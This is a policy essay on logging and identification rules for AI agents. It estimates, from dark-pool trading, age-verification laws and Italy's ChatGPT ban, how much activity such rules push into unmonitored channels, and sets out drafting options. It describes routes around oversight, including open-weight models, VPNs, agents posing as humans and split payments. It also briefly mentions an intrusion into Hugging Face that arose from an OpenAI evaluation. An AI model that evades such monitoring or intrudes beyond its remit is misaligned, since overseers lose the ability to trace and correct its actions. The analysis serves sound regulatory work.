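The clearest result is that trading moved across the venue boundary when the reporting duty fell on the venue, but not when it fell on every broker. The effects of legal entity and country are harder to separate, because a bank that moved a swap from New York to London often changed both. Whichever mattered, the move cost little for a bank that already had an office on the other side of the boundary. The bond evidence doesn't settle whether activity also moves between products to avoid reporting.

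Dealers could easily move euro swaps abroad to avoid the rule, but moving dollar swaps was much harder because most possible trading partners were already subject to the rule. Customers stayed on the regulated venues because they got better prices there. A rule for AI agents could likewise cover the businesses that agents need to deal with, or make the logged service more valuable to its users.

The audit trail is also easier to enforce than agent rules, because investors in US shares nearly always need a broker, and regulators can take away a broker's licence. Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home needs no licensed intermediary, so a duty to report every agent action could legally apply to everyone and still depend on that person's voluntary compliance.

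## Estimating displacement for AI agents

The 57% and 73% displacement shares from Europe's dark pool cap describe where trading went after a ban forced it to leave, so a supervisor can't directly use them to estimate how much agent activity a logging rule would push into unmonitored channels. Users of a logged agent would be free to stay, and the supervisor first needs to know how many would leave and whether they are the ones who do the most harm. Age checks on websites and Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT are closer to an agent rule in some respects, though neither involved agents.

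### Where the comparison with share trading fails

Most of the trading rules that economists have measured were caps or price rules, which closed a channel or made it less profitable. A logging requirement does neither, since the travel firm's agent still books the same flight at the same price, and the staff may never notice the log. This difference alone suggests that fewer users would leave for unmonitored channels.

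The trading record includes only a few reporting duties, and they don't show how much agent activity oversight would displace. Traders can't escape the US audit trail by changing venue, so it doesn't show how many would leave if they could. When companies had to publish accounts to stay on the Bulletin Board, 74% of those that weren't already filing gave up their place. That share is probably far too high for agents, because publishing accounts to the world is a much heavier burden than letting a provider keep a log.

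Besides needing a licence, a dark pool has to settle its trades, which means exchanging shares and money through firms that regulators already supervise. Drafting scam emails with a downloaded model on a private machine involves no such exchange. The trading evidence is therefore most useful for agents that spend money and least useful for agents that only produce text or code.

Trading figures may also understate how readily agent users would scatter across small, obscure channels, because they, unlike dark pool traders, don't need anyone else to move with them.

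These differences pull in opposite directions, and there is no sensible way to combine them into a correction factor for the 73%.

### Who stays in Zhu's model, and who would leave a logged agent

The comparison is weakest on who leaves. Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, built a model that explains why traders who know something about a share's true value would mostly keep their orders on public exchanges. Regulators had feared that these traders would move to dark pools, which would make public prices less accurate.

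In the model, informed traders know whether a share is about to rise or fall. Everyone else trades for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash to pay pensions. The exchange fills every order but charges a spread. The dark pool charges no spread, because it matches orders at the midpoint, but it can fill a buyer's order only if there is a seller. If buyers outnumber sellers, the pool picks at random which buyers trade.

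Suppose the information is worth 10 cents a share and trading on the exchange costs 2 cents. An informed buyer makes 8 cents there. In the dark pool the same buyer makes 10 cents if the order trades and nothing if it doesn't, because the news will be out before there is another chance. The dark pool is the better choice only if the chance of trading is above 80%. In general, with *v* for the value of the information, *c* for the cost of using the exchange and *p* for the chance of a match, the informed trader prefers the dark pool when

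*p* × *v* > *v* − *c*

If 100 informed buyers join a pool that already has 100 ordinary buyers and 100 ordinary sellers, 200 buyers compete for 100 sellers. Each buyer has a 50% chance of trading, so the informed buyers can expect only 5 cents. Informed traders reduce each other's chances because they all want the same side of the trade. An ordinary buyer's chance is higher, averaging 75%, because it is 50% when the informed traders are buying and 100% when they are selling.

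Zhu finds that informed traders avoid the dark pool completely when their information is worth little, but some use it once their information is valuable enough to make the exchange's spread wide. Even then, the sorting can be strong. In one of Zhu's numerical examples with very valuable information, adding a dark pool cuts the typical error in the exchange's closing price from 7.1% to 2.6% of the share's volatility. Zhu also constructed a case in which a dark pool makes prices less accurate. Trading data fit the general pattern of sorting. *Dark trading and price discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015) found that dark trades carry less information than lit ones.

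The constraint that keeps informed traders on the exchange doesn't apply to agents, because a downloaded model remains available even when a hundred other people with the same plan are using it. This amounts to setting *p* to 1, which makes leaving the better choice whenever staying has any disadvantage.

Malicious users could stay with hosted agents because a weaker model is more likely to fail. Suppose a fraud scheme worth €10,000 works 80% of the time with a leading hosted agent and 60% of the time with a downloaded one. The hosted agent is then worth €2,000 more to the fraudster, who would switch to the downloaded one once logging of the hosted agent adds more than €2,000 to the expected cost of getting caught. A hosted model may also refuse to help, which lowers its value. For routine fraud, the difference in success rates may be close to zero, because open-weight models trail the best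 ones by only months.

In MIT News' *How dark pools can help public stock markets*, Zhu compares a dark pool to "a screening device" that draws away uninformed traders. An unlogged channel for agents would tend to do the opposite, attracting the people a supervisor most wants to monitor, along with many who simply value their privacy.

### What US age-verification laws did to searches

Age-verification laws are a better guide to how many people leave a service. They add a burden without requiring the service to close, many users object on privacy grounds, and anyone can switch to another site in seconds without needing others to move too.

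Since January 2023, Louisiana has required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is pornographic. More than a dozen other states passed similar laws over the next two years. Of the two largest sites, Pornhub complied or withdrew, while XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, carried on without checks.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to measure the effect. They compared searches in states with a law against an estimate of what those searches would have been without one, which they built from states that had no law. They registered their method and predictions in advance, though they had already looked at Louisiana. Over the three months after a law took effect, they found:

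| Search term | Change relative to the estimate without a law |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

A VPN (virtual private network) lets users appear to be somewhere else, including in a state without an age verification law. The results held across 3,200 estimates using varied methods, and the journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same changes for the two sites and for VPNs. Searches for both sites also closely track actual visits.

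The study clearly shows that people moved to the site without checks, but its figures can't be used to calculate what share moved. Google scales each search term separately, so the 51% loss and the 48% gain have different bases. If Pornhub had started with 200 searches and XVideos with 100, the loss would be 102 and the gain 48, which is less than half the loss. If both had started with 100, the gain would cover 94% of the loss.

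Another problem with using the 51% is that in nearly all the states after Louisiana, Pornhub blocked visitors instead of checking their ages. Much of the measured drop therefore reflects a service leaving, which is more like Europe's cap than a logging duty.

Louisiana is the better test, because Pornhub stayed open there and the age check disclosed to the site only whether a visitor was an adult. Lang and colleagues describe the pattern there as largely similar to that in other states. This suggests that privacy safeguards may not keep honest users in a monitored channel, but the evidence comes from only one state, and visitors there may not have known about the safeguard or trusted it.

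More than half of the three-month rise in VPN searches came in the first month, whereas the rise for XVideos was spread fairly evenly. A supervisor who looked only at the first few weeks would overestimate interest in VPNs. But people who have installed a VPN have no reason to search for one again, so fewer searches may not mean less use.

### What happened in Britain after July 2025

Britain began requiring age checks for pornography on 25 July 2025. The British data cover website visits rather than searches, but the requirement took effect nationwide on the same day, so there are no unaffected regions to compare.

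Estimates of displacement can depend heavily on what one counts, as two figures for Pornhub show. The company says its UK visits fell by 77%, according to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*. Ofcom's figures, reported in The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*, show its UK visitors falling by 13%, from 11.3 million in August 2024 to 9.8 million in August 2025. The sources and periods differ, but so do the measures, since one counts visits and the other visitors. Someone who used to visit every day but now visits once and leaves at the age check accounts for many lost visits but may still count as a visitor. A supervisor of AI agents who counts accounts could similarly underestimate displacement, since a firm might keep its hosted account but run most of its tasks elsewhere.

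Some of the activity seems to have stopped. Tom's Guide's *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits* reports an Ofcom finding that total visits to adult sites fell by a third. If everyone who avoided the checks had gone to another adult site, the total would have stayed about the same. Part of the fall may not be real, though, because visitors who use a VPN appear to be abroad.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) follows 58 pornography sites from April 2025 to January 2026. Traffic fell sharply at the sites that introduced age checks. Average traffic was broadly stable across the 17 that never did, but ten of them gained visitors. One went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. Ofcom also cites two 2026 US studies that measured actual visits and found people moving to sites without checks.

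Data from the 58 sites can't show where every user went. Ofcom estimates that the 100 most popular pornography sites attract only a little over 20% of UK visitors to adult sites. It examined about 200 sites and found age checks on about 90% of the busier ones, but on a quarter or fewer of the least busy. A supervisor who monitored only the main AI providers would likewise not see activity that moved elsewhere.

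ISPreview's *Ofcom Monitoring UK VPN Use Due to Circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025) quotes Ofcom's chief executive as saying that daily users of VPN apps temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million, then fell to around 1 million by the end of September. That implies about 750,000 daily users before the checks, so roughly a third of the increase remained after two months. Without a comparison group, it isn't certain that the checks caused the whole increase.

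Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8-to-14-year-olds, who were among the people the rule was meant to affect. About 8% of them opened a pornography site in a given month, often for only a few seconds. Half of that group opened only sites with age checks, and the other half opened at least one site without them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a rule can change behaviour across a whole market and still miss about half of the people it targets.

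The burden of a check also affects how many people put up with it. One pornography provider told Ofcom that it had dropped digital identity services after a week, because the process was long and users were abandoning it. Most agent users would notice a stored log much less than a request to scan their face, and many have already given their provider a name and a card number.

Agent users also have worse alternatives than Pornhub's users. Free video sites are much alike, but leaving a hosted agent can mean using a weaker model, doing more work or buying expensive hardware. Pornhub's losses are therefore better treated as an upper limit on the losses from a logging rule than as a forecast, unless the rule also makes users prove their identity.

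Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 adult sites by July 2026, and 73% of those sites then added age checks or blocked UK users. Enforcement against these sites worked better than it could against private use of downloaded models, because each site had an operator that Ofcom could investigate and fine.

### How quickly Italians got around the ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France before and after the ban.

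Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new software version fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days, there was no significant difference from the other countries. The 50% figure warrants caution because releases occurred on only about 2.4% of user-days. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did users without a listed organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the ban, estimates an immediate fall in productivity of only 8.7%.

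Italians looked for ways around the block almost at once. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by a little under 10%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed. According to *Beyond Code*, VPN searches returned to their earlier level after the ban ended, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the rise.

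Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers recovered because they had regained access to ChatGPT. The data can't confirm this because they don't show who used a VPN or for what. Some programmers may have gone back to working without AI. Others could have used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out. The Italian evidence shows that people searched for alternatives within one working day, but not what proportion of users found one.

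Anyone who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT still left a record at OpenAI, though with a location outside Italy. Under a national logging rule, a VPN would help users avoid being logged only if the AI provider logged customers in some countries and not others.

### A worked example of the recorded share

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the pieces fit together. Before a rule, 20% of agent activity leaves a record that supervisors can obtain. Afterwards 85% of activity stays with hosted providers, which record 90% of it. The other 15% moves to channels that leave no record. The recorded share is now:

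0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%

That looks like a great success. Suppose, however, that the users who leave cause 60% of all the harm. Supervisors then have records of 90% of the remaining 40%:

0.40 × 0.90 = 36%

They can trace less than half as much of the harm as the recorded share suggests. They are still better off than before, when they could trace 20% of it, assuming that harmful activity was then as likely as any other to leave a record. The rule makes harm less visible only if the leavers' share of harm, *h*, is so large that

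(1 − *h*) × 0.90 < 0.20

which means that *h* has to be more than about 78%. With 15% of activity leaving, the leavers would have to do about 20 times as much harm per task as the users who stay. In the 60% case they do about 8.5 times as much.

To judge whether such numbers are realistic, it helps to split the users into groups. These figures are invented too:

| Group | Share of all activity | Part of the group's activity that leaves | Contribution to activity leaving |
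|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Users with strong privacy concerns | 18% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Users planning harm | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.8% |

If the 2% of people who plan harm cause 61% of it, and everybody else causes the rest in proportion to their activity, the people who move to unlogged channels account for about 60% of harm, as in the example. But nearly nine-tenths of the activity that moves is honest, so most of the people a supervisor found in those channels would have done nothing wrong. The rule would make harm less visible overall only if the 2% caused more than about 84% of it.

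### Which inputs change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were. The ranges are deliberately wide.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Recorded share of activity | Recorded share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity that leaves | 15% | 2% to 50% | 88% to 45% | 36% throughout, if leavers still cause 60% of harm |
| Part of the remaining activity that providers record | 90% | 50% to 98% | 43% to 83% | 20% to 39% |
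| Leavers' share of harm | 60% | 15% to 95% | 77% throughout | 77% to 5% |
| Part of the leavers' activity that still leaves a record | 0% | 0% to 50% | 77% to 84% | 36% to 66% |

The leavers' share of harm is the input that most affects the recorded share of harm, and it has the least evidence behind it. None of the studies of age checks or of the Italian ban measured it. Ofcom's panel of children comes closest because it followed the people the rule was aimed at, but it counted visits rather than harm. Zhu's reasoning suggests the share is higher for agents than anything in the trading record would imply, but it does not show how high.

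The share of activity that leaves monitored channels is easier to bound. The age-check evidence makes 50% a reasonable upper limit for a log that users barely notice, and the true figure could well be in single digits. This share also affects how harmful the departing activity is on average. If few users leave, they are probably the most determined, but if half leave, most of them must be ordinary users whose activity does little harm. As more users leave, the recorded share of activity would therefore fall quickly and the recorded share of harm more slowly.

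The displacement share, which trading research measured best, matters little here. The example assumes that all of the departing activity ends up without a record. If only 73% did, and the rest went to channels as well logged as the original, the recorded share would be about 80% instead of 76.5%. With 57%, it would be about 82%. A drafter would learn more by finding out how much activity leaves a usable record today than by spending months refining the displacement share.

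How much the rule can gain depends on how much harm supervisors can already trace. If they can trace 50% of harm, the rule makes matters worse once the leavers cause more than 44% of it. If they can trace 80%, the threshold drops to 11%. But people who plan harm may already run their own models, so that supervisors can trace only 5% of harm before the rule. The leavers would then have to cause more than 94% of harm for the rule to make matters worse, because supervisors could trace so little of it to begin with.

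Records held by other companies also reduce the loss. If airlines, shops and payment firms still hold usable records for 20% of what the leavers do, the recorded share of harm in the example rises from 36% to 48%. In that case the rule can't leave supervisors worse off than before, however harmful the leavers are, because as much of the leavers' activity is recorded as users' activity was before the rule. Other companies hold such records for an agent that books hotels, but not for one that writes malicious code on a private machine.

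The recorded share of harm can also be misleading when a rule succeeds. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 60 of them caused by leavers, and that logging lets providers prevent half of the other 40. Eighty incidents remain, and supervisors have records of 18 of them, or 22.5%. The recorded share was 20% before the rule, so it has barely risen, although harm has fallen by a fifth.

The answer will differ by type of harm. Ordinary users unintentionally cause many of an agent's mistakes, such as a cancelled reservation or a payment to the wrong hotel, and they have no special reason to leave monitored channels. Even the intrusion into Hugging Face came from one of OpenAI's own evaluations, not from a criminal avoiding a log. If users who leave cause 15% of mistakes, in line with their share of activity, supervisors can trace 76.5% of mistakes. If those users cause 90% of deliberate fraud and leave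 no other records, supervisors can trace only 9% of it, less than half of what they could trace before. The same logging rule could therefore help supervisors trace most mistakes while making fraud harder to trace than it was without the rule.

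## Writing the rule and checking for displacement afterwards

A logging rule works best if ordinary users have little reason to leave the logged service and those who do leave still have to deal with a company that keeps records. Drafters can influence both conditions by choosing who must keep records, what the rule covers and who can read the records. They can also decide how the rule takes effect, which largely determines whether anyone can later tell how much activity it displaced.

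### Who should keep the record

A duty on the provider is the easiest to enforce. There are few large providers, they already process the agent's inputs and outputs, and their logs cover an agent even if it never identifies itself to a website. But a provider often doesn't know what job the agent is doing or for whom, and nobody has this duty when people run a downloaded model themselves.

A deployer such as the travel firm knows who asked for a trip and what the spending limit was. A national supervisor can also reach the firm when the firm's provider is abroad. But there are many small deployers, each would control the evidence against itself, and none can log what its staff do through personal accounts.

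A deployer may also be unable to comply alone. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that disclosure duties don't solve the problem of divided responsibility. If a rule requires the travel firm to keep a log, it should at least require the firm's provider to supply software that can produce one.

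The duty could instead fall on the website or payment firm that receives the agent's action. Chan and colleagues suggest that these companies could refuse agents without an identifier, which would put pressure on agents wherever they run. But the recipient's records are incomplete. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

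Cloud companies are another candidate, at least for large deployments on rented machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that these companies could ask such customers to prove that they log or identify their agents. They also warn that because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. That much surveillance seems unjustified for catching agents that do ordinary tasks such as booking hotels.

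For actions that end in a transaction, it is probably best to divide the duty. Whoever runs the agent keeps a record of the instruction, the recipient keeps a record of the transaction, and both store the same reference number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording every handover between agents as well. It also suggests assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that a case doesn't depend on finding the one company that made the decisive mistake. For agents that only produce text or code, the provider is usually the only party that can realistically take on the duty.

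### One definition or a list of products

With a list of covered products, companies know whether they have to comply and supervisors know whom to inspect. But the list is out of date as soon as somebody launches or renames a product, and users can move to a product that isn't on the list.

A list also treats a product as equally risky wherever it runs. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude managed a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A supervisor who approved the product after the office trial would have learned little about how it would perform at the newspaper.

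A single definition based on what the software does covers new products automatically and removes the incentive to relabel them. UK financial regulation already works roughly this way, and PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026) reports that the FCA has updated its guidance for agent products. The drawback is uncertainty about borderline cases, and a broad definition can cover software nobody had in mind, such as a script that tops up a travel card.

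The better draft would use a functional definition and attach a list of examples marked as non-exhaustive. The supervisor could then add examples without changing the law.

### What monitored agents get in return

A drafter could give people a reason to use logged agents, such as access to websites, legal protection or refunds. Better prices similarly kept customers on the new US swap venues.

The main attraction of Warner's draft bill is the access it would give registered agents to large platforms. If a platform refused a registered agent on privacy or security grounds, its provider would have provisionally 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. Any fees would have to be proportionate to the platform's costs and risks. A platform that connected its own agent to its services would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection.

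These clauses respond to the objection that platforms will use identifiers to exclude rivals, which they have a motive to do. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that agents can help people avoid manipulative page designs and find the best deals. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the concern that platforms will push users toward their in-house agents.

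The draft may still not protect small providers well enough. The FTC could overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform submitted, and the clause sets no deadline for the decision. A shopping agent that waits a year for readmission may lose all its customers. But platforms can have good reasons to refuse. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several unresolved questions about the bill, including whether mandatory access might give attackers extra openings.

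British banking has a working model of access in return for regulation. According to the UK Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, published in July 2026, banks must let regulated firms read a customer's account or start payments from it if the customer agrees. The nine largest banks and building societies must also provide a standard technical connection. The Treasury says free access has helped new firms enter the market. But it also says that banks have little incentive to invest in new services and that large companies might use the free connections on a huge scale, so it wants the regulator to be able to allow charges. Anyone drafting a rule that promises agents free access should decide at the start how the rule will work when the number of agents has grown a thousandfold.

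Legal protection costs the platforms nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could take compliance into account when deciding how far users are liable for agents they run themselves. Under Warner's draft, an agent approved by a recognised certifier would be presumed to meet its duties unless an opponent showed otherwise. Certifiers might become lenient, however. The draft excludes a certifier that gets most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it would allow one funded by ten providers who all want an easy test.

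Refunds are easier for users to appreciate. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* says American Express introduced the first card-scheme protection for purchases by agents in April 2026. Governments could go further, and Freshfields (2026), a law firm, suggests the UK's rules on payment fraud as a model. When a fraudster tricks somebody into sending money, the sender's payment firm must usually reimburse the victim up to £85,000, and the receiving firm covers half. If payment firms bore similar losses for agents' mistakes, they would want a record of what the user had asked for. Limiting refunds to identified agents would also give users a reason to choose those agents, though it would be harsh on somebody who didn't know that an agent was unregistered.

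None of these benefits would attract many fraudsters. In the invented example used earlier to estimate displacement, 14.8% of activity leaves monitored channels, with 13 points coming from honest users and 1.8 from users planning harm. If refunds and access persuaded half of that honest activity to stay, only 8.3% would leave, and the harmful share of it would rise from about 12% to 22%. Supervisors would trace hardly any more fraud through the logs, but they would come across fewer innocent people when they looked for fraud in unmonitored channels.

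### Exemptions for small firms, small payments and open-source developers

A one-person developer can't run a compliance department, and a large company can bear a fixed cost more easily. Exempting small providers would therefore protect competition. It would also give users who dislike logging a legal way to avoid it, as the Pink Sheets did for companies that didn't want to publish accounts. A lighter duty is safer than a complete exemption. For example, a small provider could report only how many customers and agent payments it has, which would at least show the supervisor whether users were moving to it in large numbers.

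Open-source developers need different treatment because they don't control who runs their code. The duty should fall on whoever operates the agent, and publishing software should not by itself count as operating it. Chan and colleagues also propose free tools for adding identifiers. They compare these to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that helped make encrypted connections common by automatically issuing free security certificates to websites. A home user could then give an agent an identifier without buying a service from a large provider.

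An exemption for small transactions gives people a reason to split large ones. A rule for AI agents could therefore add up a customer's payments over a month, much as the US large trader rule adds up trades.

Exemptions based on risk fit the purpose of a rule more closely. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on services such as scientific platforms that handle dangerous pathogens, and on business rather than personal use. But someone has to classify each use, and companies will argue for the category with lighter requirements. A drafter can reduce these arguments by basing the category on something another company can check, such as the type of merchant or the amount paid, instead of the provider's description of its product.

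### Who can read the logs

Continuous reporting would let a supervisor look for patterns across companies and find problems that nobody had complained about. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that existing arrangements for occasional oversight don't equip regulators to supervise agents effectively or step in when needed. If companies keep their logs until a supervisor has a reason to ask for them, the supervisor has to know which company to ask, and the logs have to still exist by then.

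But a central database of agents' actions would raise the same fears about privacy and hacking as the US audit trail for share trading, and a government could search it for purposes unrelated to the rule. Private logs reduce these risks but don't remove them, because hackers can also break into a provider.

A reasonable compromise is for companies to report totals regularly and keep individual records themselves. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reader only as much detail as a legitimate purpose requires. Investigators who wanted identifiable records would have to show a compelling need, persuade an independent adjudicator, or both. The rule should also set a date for deleting logs, to limit what a thief could steal.

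Several designs try to separate the agent's record from its user's name. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a cryptographic check that confirms a user is a real legal person without exposing the user's identity. China has built a national system that relies on institutions instead, which He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe from the inside, since they include its designer and staff of the bodies that run it. Its operators planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026. It works as follows:

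1. A person proves their identity once, including by a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives a second state body, the State Information Center, a reference number but no name.
2. The person links an agent, and the Center issues it a credential showing that it belongs to a verified person.
3. A website that wants accountability checks a proof based on this credential each time the agent makes a request, and keeps the proof. It never learns the user's name.
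4. After a suspected crime, a legal authority orders the Center to reveal the reference number behind the agent, then orders the ministry to reveal the name behind the number.

This protects users well against shops and platforms, but much less against the state, which can lawfully compel both bodies. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that authorities might gradually extend tracing from serious crime to minor infractions. They recommend an independent overseer, published statistics on tracing, and powers that expire unless renewed. A drafter elsewhere could adopt all three safeguards without adopting the Chinese system.

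Verified identity has other limits. A criminal can pay someone else to pass the face check, and that person can then link any number of agents without another check. An investigator who traces the agent will reach a real person who may have known nothing about the crime. A fraud victim also can't find out who owns an agent without going through the authorities. Linking an agent is voluntary under current law, so coverage will depend on how many websites require the credential.

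Privacy safeguards are worth having even if, as Louisiana's age checks suggest, they don't keep many users in logged channels.

### Recognising foreign providers

If a rule accepts only domestic providers, users who prefer a foreign model must either give it up or leave the logged channel. The supervisor could let them use it within the logged channel by accepting foreign providers that keep the required records, name a local representative and answer requests within a fixed time.

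The obstacle is that countries have little to recognise yet. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole course of delegation to an agent. He et al. say that China's agent credentials don't work in other countries' systems, and that no agreements exist to make them work there. They argue that a country with strong courts must not honour tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards. They predict that the market for agents will divide between these two groups of countries.

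Recognition should therefore be conditional. A domestic business such as the travel firm could still use an unrecognised provider, but it would have to keep the record itself. This duty wouldn't cover private individuals, but it would stop a firm from escaping the rule by changing supplier. The supervisor would also need to withdraw recognition if a provider stopped answering requests, giving customers enough notice to move.

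### A rule for agents that make payments

These choices are easiest to apply to payments, because most payments go through a regulated company. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's financial regulator is planning a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The table gives alternative wordings for the main parts of a rule, with the route a user would probably take to avoid each.

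| Part | Possible wording | Likely route out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, narrow | "A company that hosts an AI agent must record each payment the agent makes." | Run the agent privately, or leave a person to press "pay" |
| Trigger, broad | "This rule applies when an AI system prepares or submits a payment from an account held in this country, wherever the system runs and whether or not a person approves the last step." | Pass the agent off as a human customer, or pay from an account abroad |
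| Record, minimal | "The record must show the payee, the amount and the date." | None needed, because the payment firm already has these details |
| Record, complete | "The record must show everything the agent did." | Move to a private or foreign agent to protect personal or business information |
| Record, intermediate | "The record must show the payment's reference number, the agent's identifier, the user's instruction and spending limit, and any approval by a person." | Give the agent vague instructions, such as "buy what we need" |
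| Exemption by payment | "Payments under €100 are exempt." | Split one purchase into several |
| Exemption by provider | "Providers with fewer than 10,000 customers are exempt." | Switch to a small provider, or divide a large one into several companies |
| Exemption by total | "A customer's agent payments are exempt until they reach €500 in a calendar month, counting all the customer's accounts at the same payment firm." | Spread payments across several payment firms |

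The best combination would be the broad trigger, the intermediate record and the exemption by total. The agent's operator would send the identifier with the payment and keep the instruction for a year. The payment firm would store the identifier with the transaction. People who run an agent only for themselves would have to send an identifier but not keep a log, which would spare hobbyists most of the work.

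Suppose the Lisbon agent spends €900 despite its €600 limit. The payment firm's record shows €900, the operator's record shows the limit, and the reference number connects them. Without the operator's record, the bank would see an ordinary purchase by a customer with enough money. Even with both records, somebody has to bear the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill has no provision for who pays when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority, so a rule for payment agents should settle that question separately.

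The word "AI" in the trigger is a weakness. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. A firm could avoid the rule by doing something similar with ordinary accounting software, or by claiming that it does. The drafter could instead cover any software that chooses a payee or an amount, but that would include many harmless programs. It is probably better to keep "AI" at first and see whether firms abuse the distinction.

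The easiest way for a fraudster to escape oversight of AI agents is to use one that poses as a human customer. Payment law could make this less convenient. UK rules often require a bank to check that its customer is the one making a payment, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says these checks work better for humans starting payments than for agents making many payments on their own. In its July 2026 consultation, the Treasury asks whether the checks need to change.

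If the government creates an easier procedure for agents, it could limit that procedure to agents with an identifier. A user whose agent posed as a person would then have to keep approving payments by hand, losing much of the benefit of having an agent. The incentive to use an identifier would be weaker for small payments that banks already let through without a check. The restriction also wouldn't stop a fraudster who is willing to approve each payment.

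The definition of "payment" also matters, because a rule limited to cards and bank transfers would leave out stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, reports that a stablecoin technology firm has joined the two card networks and about two dozen companies to standardise how agents get authority to pay. A common standard could carry the identifier across all these payment methods. But people can send stablecoins from a privately held wallet without using a payment firm, and the rule would then have to require the shop that accepts them to record the identifier.

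### Measuring every channel before the start date

A supervisor needs at least a year of figures from before the rule, because travel and shopping vary with the seasons. If possible, it should start measuring before the final text appears, because firms may prepare or move early, as some did before Europe's dark pool caps and the US swap rule.

The EU has an unusual opportunity to measure how companies use agents in fields such as hiring before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the Council's final approval, in June 2026, of a delay to those duties, which gives supervisors until December 2027. Some companies may already have changed their plans, since they have known about the duties since 2024.

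No single figure covers all the channels, and each available one can mislead:

| Channel | What to count before and after | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered hosted agents | Agent payments and active customers | Providers relabel products, or customers keep an account but use it less |
| Foreign providers | Domestic firms' spending on foreign AI services | Prices change, or firms buy chatbots rather than agents |
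| Models on private machines | Anonymous surveys of firms, and cloud rentals large enough for a leading model | People conceal their use, and renters have other purposes |
| Employees' personal accounts | Anonymous staff surveys, and outside applications connected to work systems | The habit existed before the rule |
| Agents posing as humans | Orders that detection tests flag at a sample of websites | Better tests look like growth in agents |
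| Direct connections | Purchases that arrive through a sample of companies' agent connections | Use was already growing |

The supervisor should also make test purchases through every channel and then try to obtain the records. If investigators can match a payment to an instruction in only 60 out of 100 tests, the logs are much less useful than a count of compliant providers suggests. Running the same tests before the rule takes effect would let the supervisor measure how much the rule improves the records.

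### Phasing in the rule

Applying the rule to some users first, and to the rest six months or a year later, creates a comparison group. It is best to choose the first users at random, as the SEC did with stocks for its price-step pilot.

The choice of what to divide affects the measured displacement. Suppose the rule applied to a random half of hotel websites, each half normally took 1,000 bookings a day, and users moved 40 of those bookings from the covered hotels to the others. The covered hotels would then have 960 bookings and the others 1,040. The difference of 80 is twice the number that moved, because each moved booking lowers one group's total and raises the other's.

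Dividing customers avoids most of this problem, since a business can't easily turn into a different customer. Payment firms could assign business customers to an early or a late group at random. Providers would report counts for both groups but keep the new records only for the first. With invented daily figures for each 1,000 customers, the result might look like this:

| | Early group | Late group |
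|---|---|---|
| Payments by covered agents | 400 → 340 | 400 → 390 |
| Payments that look automated but come from no covered agent | 60 → 95 | 60 → 70 |

Covered payments fell by 60 in the early group and by 10 in the late group, so the rule removed about 50. Unexplained automated payments rose by 35 in the early group and by 10 in the late group, so about 25 of the 50 reappeared there, a displacement share of roughly half. The other 25 may have stopped, moved to another logged channel or escaped detection.

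The method fails if providers decide that running separate systems is too much trouble and log every customer from the first day. The supervisor should ask providers about this in advance. If they can't treat customers differently, the supervisor could phase in the rule by provider, though with only a few large providers the comparison would be much less precise.

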